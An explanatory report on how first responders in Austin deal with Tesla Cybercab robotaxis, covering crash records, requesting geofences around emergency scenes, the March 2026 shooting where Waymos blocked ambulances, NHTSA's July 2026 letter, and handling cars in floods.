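Much of this applies to any electric car. Any large lithium-ion battery can stay charged after a crash, give off toxic gas and catch fire again hours later. Electric cars also generally move quietly, have orange high-voltage cables and take more water to extinguish than gasoline cars when the battery burns. A firefighter who has trained on other makes already knows about the most dangerous parts of the job.

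One reader of The Autopian, who described handling more than 100 collisions as a volunteer firefighter and medic, found nothing in Tesla's instructions that differed from those for other electrified vehicles. The reader considered the airbags the biggest danger and would start by removing a piece of the low-voltage battery's ground cable. The reasoning about airbags is sound, but this old habit could cause trouble on a Cybercab because the cable is under a hood that the crew may be unable to open, and cutting it alone may leave the airbag circuit powered.

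The Cybercab shares some hazards with other Teslas. The Autopian notes that their emergency door releases can also break the window. The Cybercab's additional hazards are its remotely opened hood, sprung doors and paired seats, and the risk that it drives off.

Firefighters could learn most of these differences in an afternoon. The exception is the second loop, where speed comes from having found it before.

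### Cybercab crashes so far

The first reported Cybercab crash happened in spring 2026, before the Austin service opened. A photograph on social media showed the car wedged in a line of damaged vehicles. Guessing Headlights' *Tesla’s Cybercab Gets Into Its First Accident* inferred from the photograph that a human driver had hit the Cybercab from behind and pushed it into the vehicle ahead.

Federal records listed eight Cybercab crashes by mid-November (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Four involved driverless cars in Austin. The other four involved test cars with a steering wheel and a human supervisor, in Austin, Tampa, Philadelphia and Lehi, Utah.

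Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that none of the four cars in the driverless crashes was going faster than about 5 mph. Loynds describes one car hitting a pothole, another crossing a sidewalk and dropping off the curb, and two being hit by other vehicles. Crashes like these rarely trap anyone, so they provide almost no evidence of how well the rescue instructions work.

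Accounts differ on injuries. Loynds mentions a 5 mph crash in Austin that caused a minor injury and involved a hospital. Webtekno reports that both crashes with injuries happened during faster runs with a test driver. Loynds may be describing the supervised crash in Austin, but 5 mph doesn't fit Webtekno's account, so it is uncertain whether anyone has been hurt in a driverless Cybercab.

The most violent crash in Loynds's account was a 53 mph collision with a passenger car. The federal report lists the injuries as unknown. Given the speeds Webtekno reports, the Tesla must have been one of the supervised cars. Four of the eight crashes involved supervised cars, so a crew should look for a steering wheel before relying on the standard diagram.

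Loynds also writes that Tesla's remote operators caused some of its robotaxi crashes, and that every remote takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision. A takeover that went well wouldn't appear in a crash report, so the reports can't show how often takeovers end in a collision. Still, responders who ask Tesla to drive a lightly damaged Cybercab away should stand well clear of it.

A Cybercab lost the whole outer skin of its left door in a Philadelphia crash in early October, according to *Tesla Cybercab loses its entire door panel in a Philadelphia crash* (Lambert, 2026). Photographs showed bare wiring and the window mechanism, but the glass was intact and the frame didn't appear bent. Lambert explains that the panels are molded plastic, held on by fasteners that a mechanic reaches from the inside. A missing panel may therefore make a crash look worse than it was, so rescuers should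 judge the damage from the steel underneath and the area around the strut.

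## How to keep Cybercabs out of closed roads and emergency scenes

Keeping Cybercabs out of closed roads saves crews from having to push or tow them, and Tesla has two ways of doing it. It designed the Cybercab to detect sirens, flashing lights, cones and hand signals, and it will put a temporary geofence around a scene when a first responder phones to ask for one. Detection helps only if the car interprets the scene correctly. A geofence doesn't depend on that, but somebody at a busy scene or in the dispatch center has to request it.

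### What the car should notice by itself

The Cybercab detects sirens with microphones on its B-pillars, as The Autopian notes, and presumably flashing lights with its cameras, as the Model Y does. The table combines The Autopian's quotes from the Cybercab's plan with the fuller description in Tesla's April plan for the Model Y.

| What the car meets | What Tesla designed it to do | What Tesla leaves open |
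|---|---|---|
| An emergency vehicle approaching with lights or siren | Slow down and yield, or pull over at the nearest safe place | Whether that place is clear of the emergency scene |
| An emergency vehicle following with lights and siren | Pull over and park | How long it takes in heavy traffic |
| Clearly visible hand signals from first responders | Respond to them | Which signals it knows, and from how far away |
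| A path marked by cones | Follow the path | What it does when cones close the whole road |

A Cybercab should pull over when an ambulance needs to pass. But at the edge of a fire scene, the crew usually wants the car to leave, and on a street full of fire engines, the nearest safe place to stop may still be in someone's way.

Cones have a similar problem, because a car that can follow a path between cones may not recognize that a row of them means "road closed." Where there is an open side street, an officer could angle the cones toward it so that the car would only need to follow them, which is the behavior Tesla describes.

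Tesla added the sentence on hand signals and cones to the Model Y plan between August 2025 and April 2026. It is unclear whether the cars had gained a new ability or Tesla was describing one they already had. Austin's responders were still complaining about missed hand signals that April, Matthew McElearney told Axios, but their complaints were about driverless cars in general.

An officer in a dark uniform at 2 a.m., with headlights and smoke behind them, may not count as "clearly visible." Tesla's account of how the Model Y responds to emergencies doesn't mention flares, smoke or fire hoses, so crews have no reason to expect a Robotaxi to recognize any of these.

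### How to request a geofence

First responders can ask Tesla to redirect its cars around a road closure, construction, road maintenance or an emergency. Under the Model Y plan, the caller gives Tesla:

- their name, agency and badge or identification number
- the latitude and longitude of the closure
- the reason for it
- how long it will last, if known
- their phone number

Tesla then blocks Robotaxi service within 1,000 feet of that point for about an hour, unless the caller asks for a different duration. The caller can also extend the block until further notice.

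The plan is inconsistent about which number to call for a geofence. Its geofencing instructions give the first-responder line, but a paragraph just above them routes geofence requests through Roadside Assistance, as Tesla's August 2025 version did. The first-responder line looks like the better choice because it is newer. Dispatchers should confirm the number with Tesla before they need it.

The coordinates are the hardest detail to provide. An officer at a closure knows the street corner but probably not its latitude and longitude, which a dispatcher can read from a mapping screen. In Austin, an error of one hundredth of a degree moves the geofence's center by more than half a mile and leaves the scene entirely outside it. Reading the numbers back and naming the nearest intersection would catch most errors.

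Tesla doesn't commit to how quickly the geofence will take effect. The plan also doesn't say whether a car already inside the circle will drive out, stop where it is or finish its trip. A caller should ask about both.

It is unclear whether Tesla changed any of this for the Cybercab, because The Autopian's excerpts from the Cybercab's plan don't include the geofence terms. The procedure is probably the same, since Tesla's rescue guide for the car lists the same first-responder line and refers readers to the interaction plan. Until Tesla confirms that, callers should ask for the block to cover both Cybercabs and Model Ys.

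### Example: a two-mile closure

A circle with a radius of 1,000 feet covers about 72 acres, which is a large area for a house fire. If a city block and its street together measure about 350 feet across, the circle covers around 25 blocks, most of which may still be open to other traffic.

A long closure is harder to cover because each circle spans at most 2,000 feet of road. If police close a straight road for two miles, or 10,560 feet, the caller needs six circles.

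It is better to overlap the six circles than to have them only touch, because the geofence would narrow to nothing at each point where they touched, and a car could approach the road there along a side street. Spacing the centers a third of a mile apart, with the first and last a sixth of a mile from the ends of the closure, makes the circles overlap enough that the geofence reaches at least 475 feet to each side along the whole closure.

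That means six pairs of coordinates instead of one. Tesla's plan offers only a circle around a point, though the company may be able to draw a line or a custom shape on request. For a parade or a marathon, the city can send the route days ahead. For a gas leak along a main road, it is probably quickest to request one circle at each end, where most cars would enter, and fill in the middle afterward.

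### Several closures and several companies

Tesla's geofence affects only Tesla's cars. In March 2026, The Texas Tribune reported that Tesla, Volkswagen and Zoox were testing self-driving cars in Austin, where Waymo was already carrying passengers. Each company that files an interaction plan with the state supplies its own contact details. Nuro's *First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), for example, lists an emergency hotline with a California area code.

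Suppose one dispatcher has to phone every company about every closure, and each call takes three minutes:

| | One closure | Three closures |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla only | 1 call, 3 minutes | 3 calls, 9 minutes |
| Four companies | 4 calls, 12 minutes | 12 calls, 36 minutes |

The three minutes are an assumption and don't include time on hold. If the dispatcher leaves out the duration, Tesla's first geofence will expire about an hour after it starts, perhaps while the crew is still working. Asking for "until further notice" avoids that, but then somebody has to remember to cancel it.

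During large incidents, the city emails the companies, which is much faster for the dispatcher because one message can go to all of them. But somebody at each company still has to read it and draw the geofence. The email address in Tesla's plan is unmonitored, so the city needs a different one.

There is no public evidence that Austin has a shared or automatic feed that sends every closure to every company. Such a feed would help most with the short, unplanned closures that don't justify an email to the whole industry. Officers or dispatchers would need to enter each closure promptly and remove it when the road reopens.

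California's new rules set time limits that Senate Bill 2807 in Texas does not. Local officials in California can require companies to keep driverless cars out of an active emergency zone within two minutes, and companies must answer a live emergency line within 30 seconds, according to Teslarati.

### The shooting on 1 March 2026

Austin has already seen both defenses fail in one night, with Waymo's cars. A gunman killed three people and injured 15 near Buford's, a bar on West Sixth Street, and the first 911 call came at 1:58 a.m. About eight minutes later, a Waymo stopped in the middle of Nueces Street in front of a responding ambulance, according to a city hearing that The Austin Chronicle covered. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the car was on its way to pick up a passenger. The ambulance turned around and took another route.

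An officer got into the Waymo and told its remote operator there was an active shooter. The Tribune reported, based on a bystander's video, that the officer drove the car into a parking garage within a minute and a half of arriving. Police later told the City Council that driving it manually took an officer a few minutes, according to Texas Public Radio (2026). An officer could not do the same with a Cybercab unless Tesla unlocked its joystick.

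A second blockage that night may have been worse than the one in the widely shared video. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances between Sixth and Seventh streets when they found four or five Waymos lined up at Sixth and Guadalupe, with ambulances waiting behind them. Battalion Chief Matt Holmes told the hearing that firefighters and police spent several minutes using hand signals to try to send the cars south. The cars stayed where they were through several cycles of the traffic light and moved only after responders reached Waymo's remote staff.

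Council member Paige Ellis said the geofence took effect about half an hour after dispatch told the companies to stay clear, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting*. EMS commander Roger Patterson said it was "significantly smaller" than the 1,000-foot radius the city expected.

Even a geofence that took ten minutes to set up would have been too late to keep the car off Nueces Street. One that took two minutes might have worked if dispatch had sent the request within about five minutes of the first call. There was a little more time in the case of the cars at Sixth and Guadalupe. So in the first minutes of an emergency, crews depend mostly on what the cars recognize on their own.

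EMS officials have consistently said that the delay did no serious harm. Two days after the shooting, Natario (2026), in *Video shows Waymo robo-taxi stopped in the road blocking first responders*, reported EMS chief Robert Luckritz as saying that crews were on the scene within 57 seconds and that the blockage probably had no effect on patients. Other ambulances had reached the victims. This is good evidence about the effect of the car on Nueces Street, but weaker evidence about the ambulances at Sixth and Guadalupe, because Luckritz was answering questions about the video and the published accounts don't say how long those ambulances waited or whether they were carrying patients.

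In its first public statement, Waymo thanked first responders and promised "continuous learning" but didn't address what had happened. Ellis and four other council members signed a letter to the company, but Waymo declined to attend the council's public hearing on 29 April. It told the Chronicle that it had already answered the city's questions and provided a confidential account of the event, including planned improvements to its emergency procedures. Because that account is confidential, the public can't check why the cars ignored the hand signals or why the geofence took so long.

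At the hearing, Holmes also described a Waymo that drove into a fire scene in October 2025, backed over a hose and got stuck when the hose filled with water. Police Lt. William White said officers had seen driverless cars struggle with human traffic control since July 2023, "complying more with traffic signals than they are with the officers". If that is right, police could try switching the signal to match their directions or turning it off, but neither option is quick or has been tested on a Tesla. After the hearing, the city wanted faster geofences, better access to company data and a clearer way to cite violations.

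### The federal letter of July 2026

On 8 July, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. In the letter, NHTSA (2026) rejected the defense that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and called the failure to handle them a "functional insufficiency". It told companies to focus on fixing the problem immediately and said it would hold meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions. It also warned that it would use its enforcement powers against companies that left serious safety problems unaddressed.

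Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) noted that NHTSA's letter named no companies or incidents. The article mentions a Waymo that partly blocked the route of fire trucks heading to a burning apartment building in Dallas in late May. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) treated Waymo as the clear target. Tesla was also running driverless cars by then, so it presumably received the letter.

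A week later, NHTSA had not opened a safety investigation into the problem, and it was unclear how the agency could punish a company for something that can get a human driver fined or jailed. There is no public account of what the companies proposed at the July meetings or whether Tesla took part.

The letter also sets no measurable standard, such as how far away a car must recognize a flare or how soon a geofence must take effect. NHTSA could set one later. It said in *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, which announced the letter, that it had begun work on performance standards for driverless cars and on its first major safety guidance for their developers since 2017. Neither would necessarily cover emergency scenes, though omitting them would be odd after this letter.

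### What is known about Tesla's cars

Waymo's cars have different sensors and software, so their failures don't show how a Cybercab would behave at a shooting or a fire. There is little evidence about Tesla's own cars.

The wrong-way report in the city's incident log is unverified and predates the Cybercab's passenger service. But a road closure poses the same problem, because the map is wrong and the car has to follow the signs or the officer instead.

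Carscoops' *A Tesla Robotaxi Got Boxed In By Bollards* (2026) reported in August that one of Tesla's cars had driven out through the bollards around it. This did not happen at an emergency scene, and hitting a flexible plastic post would be much less alarming than hitting a steel one. Still, it is a reason for caution about light barriers, and for crews that box in a Cybercab to chock its wheels as soon as they safely can.

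There is no public report of a Tesla Robotaxi blocking an ambulance in Austin, entering an active emergency scene or ignoring an officer's hand signals. This is mildly encouraging, but Tesla's Austin fleet was still small and mostly supervised in spring 2026, so its cars had had few chances to encounter a major emergency. There will be many more chances with hundreds of Cybercabs in service.

The city could test these measures without waiting for a real closure or emergency. A dispatcher could request a geofence on a quiet street, note how long Tesla takes to confirm it, and have an officer watch whether any Cybercab still drives through. The same officer could then try hand signals and a row of cones on a Cybercab outside the geofence, once by day and once after dark.

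## What to do with Cybercabs in storms and floods

Rain can close more roads around Austin in one night than officers could guard. Axios' *Flooding closes over 100 crossings in Austin* (2026) reports that in mid-June 2026, more than 4.5 inches fell on parts of the area in 12 hours and floodwater closed over 100 crossings. If each call took three minutes, a dispatcher would need five hours to ask Tesla for geofences at 100 crossings. The city therefore depends mainly on Tesla to keep its cars out of the water during a flood.

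### Austin's flood risk

Central Texas is nicknamed "Flash Flood Alley". A vehicle can start to move in 12 inches of flowing water, and shallower water can knock a person over, according to the City of Austin's *Central Texas Vulnerable to Severe Weather, Flooding* (2025). Water that deep would reach more than six inches up a Cybercab's body, and a passenger who climbed out could lose their footing.

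The city asks drivers to stay off flooded low-water crossings and never to drive around a barricade, and it lists road closures on a public website, ATXFloods.com. Tesla could use the site to route its cars, but whether it does is unknown. The city also warns that water on a road is hard to see at night, a particular concern for a car that navigates with cameras alone.

Floods can also develop quickly. In one Austin storm, 2 to 3 inches of rain fell in half an hour, according to FOX Weather's *Texas severe storms turn deadly after 1 person swept away by floodwaters*. One person died, and firefighters carried out nine water rescues, mostly of people stranded in vehicles or caught by fast-rising water. About 30,000 customers in Travis County lost power.

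### The storm of early October 2026

The severe weather in Leh's report on the training was a slow-moving storm system. On 29 September, *High flood risk across parts of Texas this week* (Shade, 2026) put the greatest flood risk in the Hill Country and along Interstate 35, including Austin. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin weather* (2026) reported a Flood Watch for the area until the evening of Friday, 2 October.

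The storms arrived on Thursday, when the front met tropical moisture and forecasters issued flood alerts for Central Texas (Shields, 2026, *Austin weather*). The flooding reported on Friday was outside Austin. The front had stalled over Interstate 35, San Antonio was having its second day of floods (Kirkpatrick, 2026, *Rainy front stalls over I-35, marking a second day of flooding*), and Burnet and Llano counties, northwest of Austin, had moderate flooding (Morrissiey, 2026, *Highland Lakes area sees moderate flooding*). It is unclear how much rain fell on Austin.

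It is also unknown whether Tesla paused its Robotaxi service, kept some cars off the road or carried on as normal. There are no known reports of a Tesla Robotaxi stalling in Austin floodwater, during this storm or any other. That is slightly reassuring, because bystanders have filmed other companies' cars doing so and a gold Cybercab is easy to notice. A pause could more easily go unreported, since only people trying to book a ride would notice it.

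### Tesla's weather limits

Under Tesla's April plan for the Model Y, Robotaxis can drive by day or night in light and moderate rain, fog and snow. They are not intended to drive in flooding, heavy rain or hurricane-strength winds, or on snowy or icy roads. A Robotaxi may drive while light snow is falling but should be off the road once the snow settles. The plan's weather section doesn't mention hail or tornadoes, although the city warns residents about both.

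Tesla describes four responses to weather outside these limits:

1. When it expects extreme weather, Robotaxi stops accepting new rides.
2. Cars can follow public safety alerts by avoiding the affected roads, or Tesla can order them to the nearest charging station or parking lot.
3. A car that extreme weather catches unexpectedly pulls over at the nearest safe place and parks.
4. Robotaxi Support receives a notification and can recover the car, its passengers or both.

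Tesla commits to very little in the second response, because it describes what the cars *can* do. Refusing new rides, the first response, doesn't end the rides already under way, and Tesla doesn't explain whether those passengers would reach their destinations.

The same rules probably apply to the Cybercab, though this is unconfirmed. But empty Cybercabs may drive around between rides instead of parking, so refusing new rides could leave them circulating in the rain until Tesla called them in.

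### What happened to Waymo's cars

Waymo's experience is the best available evidence on how driverless cars handle floods. On Thursday, 30 April 2026, some of its cars drove into standing water on Riverside Drive in Austin and stopped, and other drivers had to squeeze past them. Hoodline's *Robotaxis Stall in Austin Floodwaters as Cops, Feds and Lawmakers Pile On* (2026), a local aggregator's summary of KXAN footage, gives the number as "several", but an article reposted on Newswav describes two cars in KXAN's video, so two is the safer figure.

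Another Waymo blocked traffic on North Lamar Boulevard near 5th Street, apparently because of water on the road, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo caught on camera stalled by puddle on Austin road*. Unlike the car on Riverside Drive, this one did not enter the water, which Wilkins, in *Busy Roadways Clogged as Waymo Becomes Stumped by Small Puddle*, calls a small puddle. Other vehicles went around it. Making cars more cautious about water would prevent some stalls like the one on Riverside Drive but probably cause more like this one. Waymo has not publicly explained either incident.

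The cars on Riverside Drive stalled ten days after Waymo tightened its rules on flooding. On 20 April, an empty Waymo in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. The car detected the water and slowed but kept going, and the flood washed it into Salado Creek, Texas Public Radio reported. Floodwater had stranded another empty Waymo in San Antonio earlier that month.

Waymo restricted its cars the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes. On 24 April, it decided to recall all 3,791 affected driving systems, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The Austin stall therefore didn't cause the recall, although Waymo filed the paperwork six days after the stall. The restrictions were for higher-speed roads, and it is unclear whether they covered Riverside Drive.

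Waymo was still working on a permanent fix in May, when flooding led it to suspend service in Atlanta and several Texas cities, according to The Washington Times (2026). It resumed passenger service in San Antonio in September, after adjusting its weather alerts and updating its software to detect floodwater better, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026).

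Two months later, on 18 November, several Waymos got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Waymo said it had been tracking the storm and already had fewer cars out when it paused service at about 11 a.m. (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*, 2026). Having fewer cars out presumably reduced the number of stalls but didn't prevent them all.

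Tesla's cars may do better or worse than Waymo's. But the San Antonio car shows that a driverless car has to detect water and also judge whether it can get through. The depth of muddy water is hard to judge from the surface.

### Who decides when to stop

Tesla decides when rain is too heavy for its cars, because Texas cities can't order a driverless service to pause. Tesla's weather section gives no rainfall rate or water depth, so its threshold may differ from the one weather observers in the United States usually use, which classes rain as heavy above 0.3 inches an hour. The wettest areas in June averaged nearly 0.4 inches an hour for 12 hours, and the half-hour downpour that FOX Weather described fell at 4 to 6 inches an hour.

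Deciding when to stop service is harder. The Flood Watch for the October storm covered about two days of expected rain. If Tesla stopped service for every watch, it would lose a lot of business during hours when the roads were dry. It could wait for a Flash Flood Warning, which forecasters issue when flooding is imminent or has begun, but by then some cars might already be on flooded streets.

Flood alerts can come too late, and timely ones help only if the company acts on them. Waymo has had both problems. It said flooding in Atlanta in May began before forecasters had issued a flash flood advisory, according to AJC (2026). One car needed recovery and a handful of others were delayed. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reports two Flash Flood Warnings in San Antonio on the day a Waymo car drove into the water.

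In July 2026, Austin and Travis County declared a disaster ahead of forecast flooding so that they could organize their resources, according to Austin Emergency Management (2026). A declaration like that would be a good time to ask Tesla when it plans to bring its cars in and where it will park them.

### What could go wrong after a car pulls over

The nearest safe place to stop may not stay safe. Streets usually slope toward the curb, so water collects where a car would pull over, and a parking lot beside a creek can also flood. Tesla doesn't explain whether its cars take elevation into account or would move again if the water rose.

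A Robotaxi that has parked because of the weather may still be in Autonomous Mode. The Model Y plan lists four things that switch the mode off, and bad weather isn't one of them, so the car could drive away when the rain eases. Responders should treat it like any other stationary Cybercab and stay out of its path until Tesla confirms that the mode is off.

Tesla's last response, recovering the car, depends on communication and passable roads. A storm that cuts power to 30,000 customers may also knock out cell towers, immediately or when their backup batteries run down. If a parked Robotaxi loses its connection, Tesla may be unable to move it or see that the water is rising. The recovery crew also has to cross the flooded city, and Tesla gives no arrival time.

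Many Cybercabs could need help at once in a storm. If one in ten of Austin's 300 or more pulled over, Robotaxi Support would have at least 30 cars to deal with while police and firefighters were calling about others. The number of Tesla staff who would be available is unknown.

### A Cybercab near rising water

Tesla's usual steps for immobilizing a Cybercab could make things worse when water is rising, because they keep the car where it is. If the car is still dry and nobody is in danger, a crew should first ask Robotaxi Support to drive it to higher ground. The crew needs to ask early, because only a tow truck can move the car if water cuts off its low-voltage power.

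Tesla doesn't give separate instructions for each stage of a flood. The steps in this table are inferences from its guides and the city's flood advice:

| Situation | Sensible first step |
|---|---|
| Cybercab approaching a barricaded crossing | Stay out of its path and ask Tesla to stop or redirect it |
| Stopped on dry road with water rising nearby | Ask Tesla to move it to higher ground |
| Stalled in still, shallow water | Find out whether anyone is inside, then keep other traffic away |
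| In moving water, with someone inside or nobody sure | Call a swift-water rescue team |
| In moving water and confirmed empty | Leave it until the water drops, unless it endangers someone |

Finding out whether the car is empty matters more with a Cybercab than with an ordinary car, because a Cybercab can drive with nobody inside. Both Waymos caught in San Antonio floodwater in April were empty. A crew that sees only a roof above the water has to assume somebody may be inside, and could risk their lives for an empty taxi. Robotaxi Support may be able to use the cabin camera or booking records to tell the crew whether anyone is inside. If the camera feed has stopped, the crew should ask when it last worked, because a passenger may have climbed out since then.

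On its submersion page, Tesla tells rescuers to treat the Cybercab like any other submerged vehicle, so firefighters would use their normal water-rescue methods to get people out. The doors could be hard to open because they may have to swing outward against the water, so breaking a window may be quicker.

### Recovering a flooded Cybercab

A Cybercab's body doesn't pose a greater risk of shock because it is in water, according to Tesla. The greater concern comes afterward, because a waterlogged car can start an electrical fire. Tesla's procedure is:

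1. Put on protective equipment for water rescue.
2. Remove the car from the water.
3. Shut it down in the normal way, starting with the first responder loop.
4. Raise the front by about a foot so that water drains from the car and the battery pack.
5. Check the battery for hot spots with a thermal camera while loading the car for towing, and keep checking until it leaves.
6. Store it outdoors, at least 50 feet from other vehicles, buildings and anything that can burn.

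Crews shut the car down after recovering it, presumably because they can't safely work under the hood while it is submerged. The car may still have power until the shutdown, so it would be sensible to ask Tesla to immobilize it before anyone attaches a cable.

Pulling the car out of the water may conflict with Tesla's rule against letting the wheels spin. Recovery crews often winch a car up a bank on its own wheels, which could turn the Cybercab's motor and generate electricity. If the low-voltage power has failed, the parking brake should be on, so the car would drag instead of rolling. Lifting it out with a crane would avoid the problem, but the page on submersion doesn't mention winching or cranes.

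Draining the car also takes planning, because anyone lifting it has to stay at least five feet from the battery. A firefighter using a hand jack would be too close, but a tow truck's winch or boom could raise the front from farther away.

Tesla sets no minimum time for watching a flooded battery before the car leaves, although it requires at least 45 minutes without further signs of trouble after a battery fire. A tow driver who collects a flooded Cybercab should ask what the last few temperature readings were and whether they were rising. Somebody at the storage yard should also keep checking the car, although the page on submersion doesn't assign anyone that job.

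Storage would be hardest after a storm that floods several cars. Four Cybercabs parked in a square, 50 feet apart and 50 feet from everything else, would need a clear area of at least 150 by 150 feet, or about half an acre. The storage yard would also have to be on ground that doesn't flood.
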